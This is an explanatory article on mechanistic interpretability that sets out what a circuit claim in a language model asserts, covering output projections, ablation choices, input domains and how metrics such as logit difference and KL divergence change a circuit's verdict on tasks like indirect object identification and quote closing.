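# What a circuit explanation claims: choosing outputs, inputs and equivalence before the proof

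## Circuits, ablation and the parts of a circuit claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its answers. One of its main products is the circuit, a small part of a network that researchers claim accounts for one particular behaviour of the whole. The best-known example in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced one small grammatical skill to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a text-predicting model that OpenAI released in 2019.

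Twenty-six attention heads cannot run on their own, though. To check the claim, someone has to choose which prompts to try, what to put in place of the other heads, which feature of the output to look at and what counts as agreement. Each of these choices changes what the claim means.

### From a prompt to a probability

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes a text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next. It first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. From then on, the model keeps a running total at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it,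 and the stream itself does no processing.

Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, small blocks of neurons) do the reading and adding. An attention head moves information between positions, for instance from an early name to the end of the sentence. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

After the last layer the model converts the total at the final position into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into next-token probabilities:

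p(t) = exp(ℓ_t) / Σ_u exp(ℓ_u)

Here ℓ_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum, so p(Mary) / p(John) = exp(ℓ_Mary − ℓ_John). The exponent is the logit difference, which determines the ratio of the two names' probabilities but not their total.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

The residual stream is a sum, so each component's input is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. The model can therefore be drawn as a computation graph, in which the nodes are the components and each edge connects one component's output to a later component's input, so there are no loops. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges.

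The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model into graph nodes. A node may be a whole attention head, a head at one token position, or a single neuron, so a count of nodes or edges means little unless the reader knows which kind of node was used.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Wang and colleagues define it as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior", which is a causal claim about the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more cautiously, for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and adds that this definition deliberately depends on the method. The second definition describes the result of a test. Much of the difficulty with circuit explanations comes from showing that a subgraph passes such a test and then concluding that it is responsible for the behaviour.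 Sparseness matters under either definition because the entire network reproduces its own behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

### Two tasks

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small's mean logit difference across 100,000 of these sentences was 3.56 in favour of the right name. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and its average probability was 49%.

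The circuit they proposed finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Some heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before. A second group carries that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the prediction. Other heads support these steps, act as backups or make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small is now a very old model, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and the model gets some prompts wrong (its accuracy in that study was 79.7%).

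The other task, quote closing, is even simpler. A string in Python code opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model must close it with the same kind. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) included this task in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* as one of 20 small coding tasks for models they trained with most weights set to zero. In their circuit, one neuron in an early MLP responds to an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. The drawing of this circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node in these models is as small as one neuron or one channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight, so these counts are not comparable with Wang and colleagues'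 26 heads.

### Testing a circuit by ablation

The usual test keeps the circuit's parts as they are, replaces the activations of everything else with values that no longer carry their normal information, and compares the output with that of the intact model or with the right answer. The replacement is called ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the result in the notation of causal inference:

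F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for all activations a outside the circuit C

M is the model, x the prompt, ã the replacement value, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation to that value instead of letting the model compute it. "Everything else" can refer to only some of the model's other components. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so their 26 heads ran with all of GPT-2 small's MLPs intact.

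Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating one of its outgoing edges changes what only one component receives from it.

Many ablations need a corrupted prompt as well as a clean one. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt, such as the sentence about John and Mary. The corrupted prompt is similar but lacks the feature of interest. For example, "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to" keeps the grammar, but no name occurs twice, so the prompt doesn't determine a right answer. Three replacement values are common, and a single name mover head can illustrate them.

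- Zero ablation sets the head's output to a vector of zeros. On the John-and-Mary prompt the head then adds nothing to the residual stream, neither "Mary" nor the more general information that a name should come next.
- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, template by template. The average keeps what those prompts share, such as the fact that the head is outputting some name, and loses which name it is.
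- Resample ablation substitutes the head's output from a run on one other prompt. The experimenter runs the model on the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi, stores what the head wrote, and pastes that into the run on John and Mary. The head may now push towards "Gary" or "Nora".

Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on a head's average output as a fixed offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. The other two methods avoid the problem of an arbitrary value but need a source of replacement values, and the source determines which information survives. For example, half the solution to the IOI task is recognizing that one name occurs twice. This is true of every ordinary IOI prompt, so if Wang and colleagues had averaged over those prompts, the average would have preserved that information.

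The same goes for the choice of a single corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several corruptions of one IOI sentence. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps both names but reverses their roles, so an experiment with that pair picks out components that track who the indirect object is. Replacing all the names exposes many more components. Neither experiment can detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts, however much the model needs it. Scores for the same circuit can therefore vary widely with the ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that holding a circuit's structure fixed does not hold fixed the context in which it computes.

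### Six slots in a claim

The claim "This circuit explains IOI" is thus incomplete until its author fills six slots, which together make up the claim's specification. The table lists the slots and fills them in for quote closing, following *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), which is unusually open about these choices because a computer had to check the result.

| Slot | What it settles | Quote closing |
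|---|---|---|
| Output projection | The part or summary of the model's output that the claim concerns | Which of the two closing-quote tokens has the higher logit |
| Domain | The set or distribution of inputs over which the claim holds | A frozen list of 1,280 prompts, 640 for each kind of quote |
| Ablation | The value that replaces each activation outside the circuit | Zero |
| Reference | The thing with which one compares the circuit | A symbolic program that returns the closing quote matching the opening one |
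| Equivalence notion | The rule for when circuit and reference agree, with any tolerance and any interventions under which they must do so | The same choice of quote, by however small a margin, with no further interventions |
| Aggregation rule | The way results on single inputs become one verdict | Every prompt must agree, so a single mismatch refutes the claim |

If D is the list of prompts, P is the program and d(C, x) is the quote that circuit C prefers on prompt x, the claim is that d(C, x) = P(x) for every x in D. This equation shows every part of the claim except the ablation, which is implicit in C because the circuit's computation is undefined until we specify what replaces the missing edges. The equation doesn't cover how the model behaves when a third token would outscore both quotes, or on prompts outside the 1,280 in D. Somani states both limits, and also that the circuit belongs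 to a version of the model modified for the proof.

Gao and colleagues' claim about the same task differs from Somani's in nearly every part. They replaced each deleted node with its mean activation over the model's general training text, compared the circuit's outputs with the correct answers, and accepted the smallest circuit whose average loss on the task reached a target, normally 0.15. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a circuit that gave the right quote a probability of about 86% on every prompt would just meet the target. Choosing the wrong quote gives a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so a circuit could in principle choose wrongly on about a fifth of the prompts and still pass if it were nearly certain of the right quote on the rest. Somani's rule excludes even one such error, but only on the listed prompts. Neither claim implies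 the other, although "this circuit closes quotes" is a fair summary of both.

### Finding, measuring and proving

Researchers do three different things with circuits, and the word "explains" tends to blur them.

Conmy and colleagues describe how researchers usually search a model's graph for a circuit. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, then repeatedly patch activations to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each edge's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output distribution changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of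 the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had identified all 68 by hand.

The result of a circuit search is a hypothesis. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which typically patch components one at a time, from confirmatory ones, which patch everything outside the proposed circuit at once. The two can give different results. For example, if a behaviour requires two heads together, restoring either one alone in a corrupted run recovers none of the behaviour, and a researcher who relied on that experiment would conclude that neither head mattered.

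Measuring quantifies how closely a given circuit agrees with a reference. Wang and colleagues ran their IOI circuit with the other heads ablated and found a mean logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. They concluded that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This figure is an average over sampled sentences, so it doesn't show how closely the circuit matches the model on any particular sentence.

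A proof covers every member of a stated domain. When the domain is a list of 1,280 prompts and the claim concerns only which quote scores highest, running the model on every prompt is enough to prove it, as Somani acknowledges. Formal methods are needed when the domain has infinitely many members. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses techniques from neural network verification to find circuits with guarantees over continuous ranges, both of inputs and of the values patched in for the parts left out of the circuit. Sampling could test only some of these cases.

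All three activities require filling the six slots, which are easiest to overlook during the search. ACDC, for example, cannot remove any edges until someone has supplied prompts, corrupted prompts, a measure of change and a threshold. A researcher who finds a circuit with resample ablation and then scores it with zero ablation has tested a different claim from the one that guided the search.

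## Which outputs the claim covers

GPT-2 computes a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, but few circuit claims cover all of them. Somani's claim about quote closing concerns which of two logits is larger, and Wang and colleagues' claim about IOI concerns the difference between two logits. A circuit can match the model exactly under one output projection and differ greatly from it under another.

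### Five common projections

In the definitions below, F is either the model M or a circuit C. F_t(x) is the logit F gives to token t on prompt x, and p_F(t) is the corresponding probability. V is the whole vocabulary, T is a set of candidate tokens the researcher picks, a is the correct token, and b is a chosen wrong token.

| Projection | Definition | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
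| Candidate-set decision | d_T(F, x) = argmax over t in T of F_t(x) | Anything that happens to tokens outside T, and any change inside T that keeps the same candidate in front |
| Logit difference | F_a(x) − F_b(x) | An equal shift in both logits, and anything that happens to other tokens |
| Probability of the correct token | p_F(a) | Any reshuffling of the remaining probability among the other tokens |
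| Top token | argmax over t in V of F_t(x) | Any change that keeps the same token in first place, whatever its lead |
| Full distribution, usually compared by KL divergence | D(p_M ‖ p_C) = Σ_t p_M(t) ln [p_M(t) / p_C(t)] | Only an equal shift in every logit, which alters no probability |

With two candidates, d_T is the sign of the logit difference. The logit difference also includes the size of the lead, but not the pair's total probability. For example, adding 10 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" would multiply the odds that one of them comes next by about 22,000 but leave the logit difference unchanged.

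Some tasks have many right answers, so researchers group tokens. For "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the usual measure adds the probabilities of all later years and subtracts those of 17 and below. It gives the same score to a model that spreads its probability over many later years and one that puts it all on "18".

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Using it makes the whole distribution the target and also specifies how to measure the distance from it. The other four projections don't specify how to compare the two results.

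### A circuit that agrees and disagrees

Suppose that some code has opened a string with a single quote, and that the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Model's logit | Model's probability | Circuit's logit | Circuit's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single quote | 4 | 26.4% | 3 | 94.1% |
| double quote | 1 | 1.3% | 0 | 4.7% |
| comma | 5 | 71.8% | −2 | 0.6% |
| "the" | 0 | 0.5% | −2 | 0.6% |

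The model and the circuit both give the single quote a logit 3 higher than the double quote's, so they agree on the two-token decision and the circuit recovers all of the logit difference. But the model's top token is the comma, which would continue the string, while the circuit's is the single quote, which would close it. The KL divergence from model to circuit is about 3.04 nats.

That figure splits exactly into three parts. About 2.57 nats arise because the circuit puts 99% of its probability on the two quotes, while the model puts 28% on them. Another 0.47 nats come from differences in how the circuit and the model divide the remaining probability between the comma and "the". The third part, from the division between the two quotes, is zero because that division is the same in both. The logit difference measures only this last division, so in this example it reflects none of the KL divergence.

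KL divergence isn't symmetric, so swapping model and circuit in the formula changes the result to 1.23 nats. Conmy and colleagues put the model first, which penalises a circuit most for giving little probability to tokens that are likely under the model.

### Which kinds of agreement imply which

If the model and circuit have identical output distributions, they agree under every other projection in the table. Most other implications are weak. Equal logit differences guarantee the same choice between a and b, but nothing about the rest of the vocabulary. Agreement on the top token guarantees agreement within a candidate set only if the set contains that token. For example, a model and circuit that both predict a comma could still rank the quotes differently. Equal probabilities for the correct token guarantee that it is the top token for both only if that probability is above one half.

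In practice, a circuit matches the model only approximately, so we need to know how close a match is enough. The top token is guaranteed to stay the same if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the model's top two logits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a lemma of this kind to show that two different circuits can both preserve the model's predictions. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) derives bounds on the next-token distribution and the top token when a model moves from one software implementation to another. (That paper uses "logit difference" to mean the change in a token's logit between two runs, which differs from its meaning in this section.) The converse of these results doesn't hold, because two systems can choose the same token with very different logits.

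A small enough KL divergence also guarantees that the circuit and the model have the same top token. If the model's two most probable tokens differ in probability by g, any divergence below g²/2 is small enough. In the four-token example g is 0.45, so a circuit within 0.10 nats of the model must also predict the comma. If the gap is only two percentage points, the threshold drops to 0.0002 nats.

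A low KL divergence is much weaker evidence that a circuit preserves the model's choice between two unlikely tokens, because the formula weights each token by its probability under the model. Suppose the two quotes together have a probability of 1%, which the model splits 95 to 5. A circuit that reversed this split, and so chose the wrong quote, would add only about 0.03 nats to the divergence. Checking whether the circuit preserves that choice therefore requires measuring it directly.

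### Choosing the candidates

If T contains only the single quote, d_T returns the single quote for every prompt and every circuit, because no other token's logit is compared. When the reference is the full model with the same T, every circuit therefore passes, including one with no edges. The formula is still well defined, and the proof would still succeed. Somani's separate requirement that deleting any edge must change the decision on some prompt would expose the problem, since no deletion can change the decision when there is only one candidate.

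A test with two candidates is only modestly informative, because a circuit that always answered "single quote" would be right on half of Somani's 1,280 prompts. Adding candidates, however many, makes the test harder only if the model or the circuit would sometimes rank them highly.

The same holds for the wrong token in a logit difference. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) studies models that continue sequences of numerals and uses the last item in the prompt as the wrong answer. After 1, 2, 3, 4, a circuit therefore has to give 5 a higher logit than 4, but it could keep the whole logit difference while giving 6 a higher logit than both. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) studies models that read both text and images, and takes the wrong answer from another prompt chosen at random. If the right count of bananas is three and the other prompt's answer is five, the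 logit of "four" has no effect on the score.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) follows the original releases of its tasks in scoring only the first token of a multi-token answer, such as a country's name. This is a problem when two countries' names begin with the same token, because the logit difference between them is then zero regardless of what the model has learned about the countries.

### The case for a narrow projection

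An attention head that raises the logits of all names would matter a great deal to the prediction, because without it the model might not produce a name at all. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that such a head doesn't belong in the IOI circuit, whose job is to pick the right name. The logit difference between the two names excludes it, because the head raises both logits equally. A circuit that has to match the full distribution needs this head, along with whatever the model uses for grammar, punctuation and every other plausible next word. That circuit covers all text prediction in IOI sentences, so a researcher who wants to know how the model chooses between two names has to find the relevant part within a much larger circuit.

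Heimersheim and Nanda add that the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, which is a sum. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. By contrast, they point out, adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. A quantity in which contributions add up is therefore better for measuring what each component contributes. Narrow projections also make exact proof much easier, and Somani's theorem depends on one.

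### The case against

A model picks each next token from its whole vocabulary, so a claim about only two tokens may concern a choice it rarely makes. In IOI, for example, the right name gets only about half of GPT-2 small's probability on average. A circuit could redistribute most of the rest without changing the logit difference between the two names. It would still explain how the model ranks those names well, but it would be a poor guide to the model's next token.

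A patch can also improve the logit difference by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe experiments that start from a corrupted prompt, on which the model favours the wrong answer, and restore activations from the clean prompt to find which ones bring back the right answer. A patch that breaks the model pushes its output towards uniform, which reduces the wrong answer's lead. If the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, breaking the model completely brings it to 0, halfway to full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately, which catches this.

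Keeping only the top token from a model's output can hide a large effect. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports two such cases in language models with about a billion parameters, one on IOI and one on comparing years. In both, ablating the circuit shrank the correct answer's lead but left the top token essentially unchanged, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the circuit did nothing. The paper recommends reporting both the top token and the logit difference, and ideally also a divergence between the full distributions.

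### What happened when researchers compared them

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these measures as tools for finding components, on models that are now old. They also restored clean activations in corrupted runs. An earlier study had located the recall of facts in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". When Zhang and Nanda measured recovery by the probability of the right answer, the MLPs' effects at that token were 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the subject, but the ratio was 1.22 when they used logit difference. The model and the interventions were the same, yet the evidence that the last token has a special role nearly disappeared with logit difference.

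Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments show one way probability can fail as a measure. Two heads in GPT-2 small push against the right name. The right name's probability already averaged only 3% on the corrupted prompts, so no head could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which on the negative side meant −2.7 points. One of the two heads scored −2.2, so it was missed. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.05% and the measure missed both heads, while the logit difference could still detect them. They recommended the logit difference and called KL divergence a reasonable choice for circuit discovery.

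Heimersheim and Nanda likewise said they trusted the logit difference most where metrics disagree. They expected the choice of metric to matter less in tests of a finished circuit, where "all metrics should agree". But the four-token circuit passes one such test perfectly and fails another.

Conmy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite recommendation when they compared objectives for automated search. They ran ACDC with either KL divergence or a task-specific measure, and scored how well it ranked the edges of circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives roughly 0.5. On IOI, KL divergence scored 0.869 and the task measure, logit difference, scored 0.589. On the comparison of years, KL divergence scored 0.853 and the task measure, a difference in probability, scored 0.461. On a third task, completing Python documentation, the two objectives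 nearly tied.

Part of the explanation is that ACDC maximised the logit difference, and a circuit's logit difference can exceed the model's, for instance if the circuit drops the heads that push against the right name. In one run of an early version, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as the circuit shrank, against a target of 3.55. KL divergence penalises departures in either direction, but even with it, ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds. The advantage of KL divergence also depended on the algorithm, since a method that ranks components by gradients did better on IOI with the logit difference (0.836) than with KL divergence (0.789). Conmy and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an uncertain standard, because they probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

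So the two recommendations suit different tasks. The logit difference suits a person examining one head at a time, because it directly measures how much that head contributes to a particular choice. An algorithm that removes thousands of edges will exploit whatever its objective doesn't measure, so a broader objective suits it better.

Researchers have not settled on one measure since. Miller and colleagues treat the measure as a free choice, and Bayat Makou and colleagues list logit difference and KL divergence as alternative ways to operationalise faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues used logit difference both to find and to evaluate their circuits, and *Beyond Patching* still calls the gap between its values on clean and corrupted prompts the canonical statistic for IOI-style circuits. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, scores them by KL divergence, and *Differentiable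 Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) minimises KL divergence to transfer circuits from a small model to a larger one. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) combines the two measures by adding KL divergence to a penalty that falls to zero once the correct token's logit exceeds the wrong token's by a set margin. With a margin of 3, the penalty would be zero for the circuit in the four-token example, leaving only the KL term.

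The measures sometimes agree. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that its IOI circuits had both higher logit differences and lower KL divergences than those of two rival methods as the number of edges fell. Such agreement is more convincing than either measure alone, but it leaves open what to do when they conflict.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests directly whether scores conflict by computing three of them from the same runs of the same circuits. For pairs of equally large circuits, it counts how often each score ranks higher the circuit that reproduces the model's answers less well on new prompts. For circuits made by editing known ones, with resample ablation, this happened in 3.7% of pairs for KL divergence, 6.1% for logit difference and 5.2% for difference in probability. For circuits that search algorithms had found in pretrained language models, the rates were 18.0%, 16.4% and 17.6%.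 KL divergence did best on the first set and worst on the second, so the study gives little reason to prefer any of the three in general. The scores can also agree and be wrong, since all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons among the pretrained models' circuits, across three kinds of ablation.

However, this study judges success by the model's chosen answer, which is itself a coarse projection of the full output distribution. The study notes that a small change can flip the answer when the model's top answers are almost equally likely, while a large change elsewhere may leave it unchanged. Some of these reversals may therefore reflect a real difference between the two targets, although the study also traces many of them to the ablation.

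KL divergence is also prone to rounding errors. When two distributions are very similar, standard code computes their tiny divergence from much larger terms that almost cancel, so rounding errors can be larger than the divergence itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, checked the scores that a widely used type of circuit search gives to single edges. At the default numerical precision, 19% of the scores for IOI in GPT-2 small were negative or off by more than 10%, as were 46% for the comparison of years and 59% for IOI in the larger GPT-2 medium. The errors mainly affected edges with scores below about one millionth, so the thousand highest-scoring edges stayed the same, but a search with a very low threshold could wrongly keep or drop some of these low-scoring edges. At half precision the errors were much worse, and only 38%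 of the thousand highest-scoring edges in GPT-2 medium belonged in that group. Computing the divergence directly from the logits, instead of from rounded probabilities, removed almost all of these errors.

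## Which inputs the claim covers

People can recognise indirect object identification (IOI) in any number of sentences, but an experiment has to use particular ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that circuit studies never specify their tasks formally. A task is a human concept, and a dataset stands in for it, so the dataset's templates, names and sentence forms become part of the claim.

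The usual IOI templates produce only active sentences about two people with ordinary first names. Rai and colleagues count other prompts as the same task, including passive ones such as "John was given a drink by", sentences about three people, and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) observed that researchers typically find and analyse a circuit with one narrow prompt format, while the model handles many. Even if the circuit scores well on that format, the model may succeed on a new one by using the same components in the same way, using them differently, or using other components.

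### Lists, distributions and regions

The simplest domain is a finite list of prompts, like Somani's 1,280 for quote closing, and the list can be as short as one prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looks for circuits that explain the answer to a single question and may not apply to others. It reports that 1.3% of a model's connections recover about 60% of its performance on an average question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

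A distribution is a rule for generating prompts at random, such as picking one of 15 templates and then picking the names, place and object, all with equal probability. A claim about a distribution concerns an average or a rate, such as the circuit and the model disagreeing on at most 1% of prompts. The rate depends on the probabilities as well as the sentences, so using one template more often can change it.

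Templates with fixed word lists also define a finite set of inputs. With 100 names, 10 places and 8 objects, one template yields 100 × 99 × 10 × 8 = 792,000 sentences, few enough to run through a small model. But resample ablation takes its replacement values from a second prompt, so each case is a pair of prompts. The 792,000 sentences make about 630 billion pairs, so in practice researchers take a sample.

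A continuous region contains every input within a set distance of a given input x:

{x′ : ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε}

Here x and x′ are vectors, and the condition means that no coordinate changes by more than ε. The guarantees in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* cover regions of this kind. If x is an image, the region contains slightly altered versions of it. If x consists of a language model's token embeddings, almost none of the points in the region correspond to text. When ε is too small to reach any other token's embedding, a guarantee for the region covers infinitely many input vectors, only one of which corresponds to text.

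### One circuit for two tasks

Many search methods score every edge on every prompt by estimating how much the output would change if the edge carried its activation from a corrupted prompt instead. They then average each edge's scores over the dataset and keep the edges with the highest averages. This procedure doesn't check whether the prompts rely on the same edges.

Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts, such as "10 + 50 =", with entity-binding prompts, such as "The cup is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box A contains the", which the model should continue with "cup". They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of its edges and measured how much of the logit difference each circuit recovered on new prompts. A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every component ablated, though scores can fall outside this range.

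| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. It also beats the entity-binding circuit at entity binding with the same number of edges, so the search evidently hadn't found the best 5% of edges for that task. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit does account for both sets of prompts, but its score is not evidence that the model handles them with one mechanism.

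Rai and colleagues tried ten mixtures across three models with the same search method, EAP-IG, and every mixture gave a circuit that scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on repeated sequences of names scored −0.47 on IOI, while a circuit from the mixture of those two tasks scored 0.63 on each. The result depends on the search method. A cruder method, EAP, reproduced the pattern in seven of nine mixtures. One exception was arithmetic with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore say that a search can merge mechanisms without this showing in the score, but not that every mixture leads to merging.

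### Variants of one task

A dataset for a single task could accidentally contain the same kind of mixture as one that combines arithmetic with boxes. To look for this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty (such as the number of people in an IOI sentence), the sentence form or the vocabulary. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in only one of these respects.

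A transfer counted as failed if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation between test sets could explain. The table shows how many pairs of variants had circuits that transferred in both directions, in one or in neither.

| Task | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
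| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but 101 of them come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that one task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way.

The failures also vary greatly in size. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another model of similar size, eight items in boxes and asked about one of them. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.27. The eighth-item circuit showed no loss on questions about the first item. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such one-way transfers, one mechanism may include the other, or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap.

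They treat failure in both directions, where each circuit fails on the other's inputs, as the best evidence for different mechanisms. Replacing names with letters in IOI produced this result in all three models. On the letter sentences in GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 and the letter circuit 0.83. On the name sentences, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73. But one of the seven pairs that failed in both directions only narrowly qualifies, because one of its scores fell from 0.98 to 0.92, a drop barely larger than the noise threshold.

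Even these seven pairs of circuits share many edges. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 for the seven pairs. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data reached only 0.58, and two random sets of edges would score about 0.03.

### Families of prompts

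Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a much sharper division in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, a task in which the model has to favour a singular or a plural verb. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from many templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and hardly any across groups.

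The templates differ in where the next verb's subject appears. After "The authors that the guard", the next verb agrees with "guard", the last word. After "The author from the guards", it agrees with "author", so the model has to carry information forward from earlier in the sentence. This difference may explain part of the division. If so, subject-verb agreement is more than one task for GPT-2, although grammarians treat it as one.

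Wu and colleagues also studied quote closing in the sparse models from Gao and colleagues, placing strings in print statements, loops, function calls and other code. These models also used different circuits for different templates. The circuits overlapped more in sparser models, but the overlap between circuits for entirely different tasks increased by a comparable amount. The extra overlap is therefore weak evidence that the sparser models had learned one general method of closing quotes.

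In IOI, the division depends on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a circuit for each prompt by finding which earlier components made each attention head attend where it did. The prompts combined two orders of the names with 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families, depending on whether the prompt mentioned the right name first or second. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, there were more families, each small and based on the wording.

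One of GPT-2's name movers belongs to both families but receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal does not help, and the name mover relies on more general signs of sentence structure. A language model wrote and judged these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive.

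Different families of inputs don't always need separate circuits. Rai and colleagues tested the same two orders in GPT-2 small. On sentences with the right name second, the circuit from the other order scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the sentences' own circuit. But on sentences with the right name first, the circuit from the other order scored 0.55, compared with 0.59 for their own, a difference within the noise. The circuit found on sentences with the right name second therefore worked on both orders about as well as each order's own circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found that circuits for common and rare tokens differed in structure but computed the same thing.

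Researchers draw different conclusions from this variation. Franco and colleagues choose a representative circuit for each family, so the claim covers that family. Wu and colleagues object that people can phrase a task in countless ways, so it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers the whole task. They also report a case in which an intervention based on one sentence's circuit, meant to encourage plural verbs, encouraged singular verbs in another sentence.

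### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose using the model's own activity to divide a dataset. Their method scores every edge on each prompt. For each prompt, it marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, then compresses the pattern of marks to 20 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar patterns, and the usual search finds one circuit per group.

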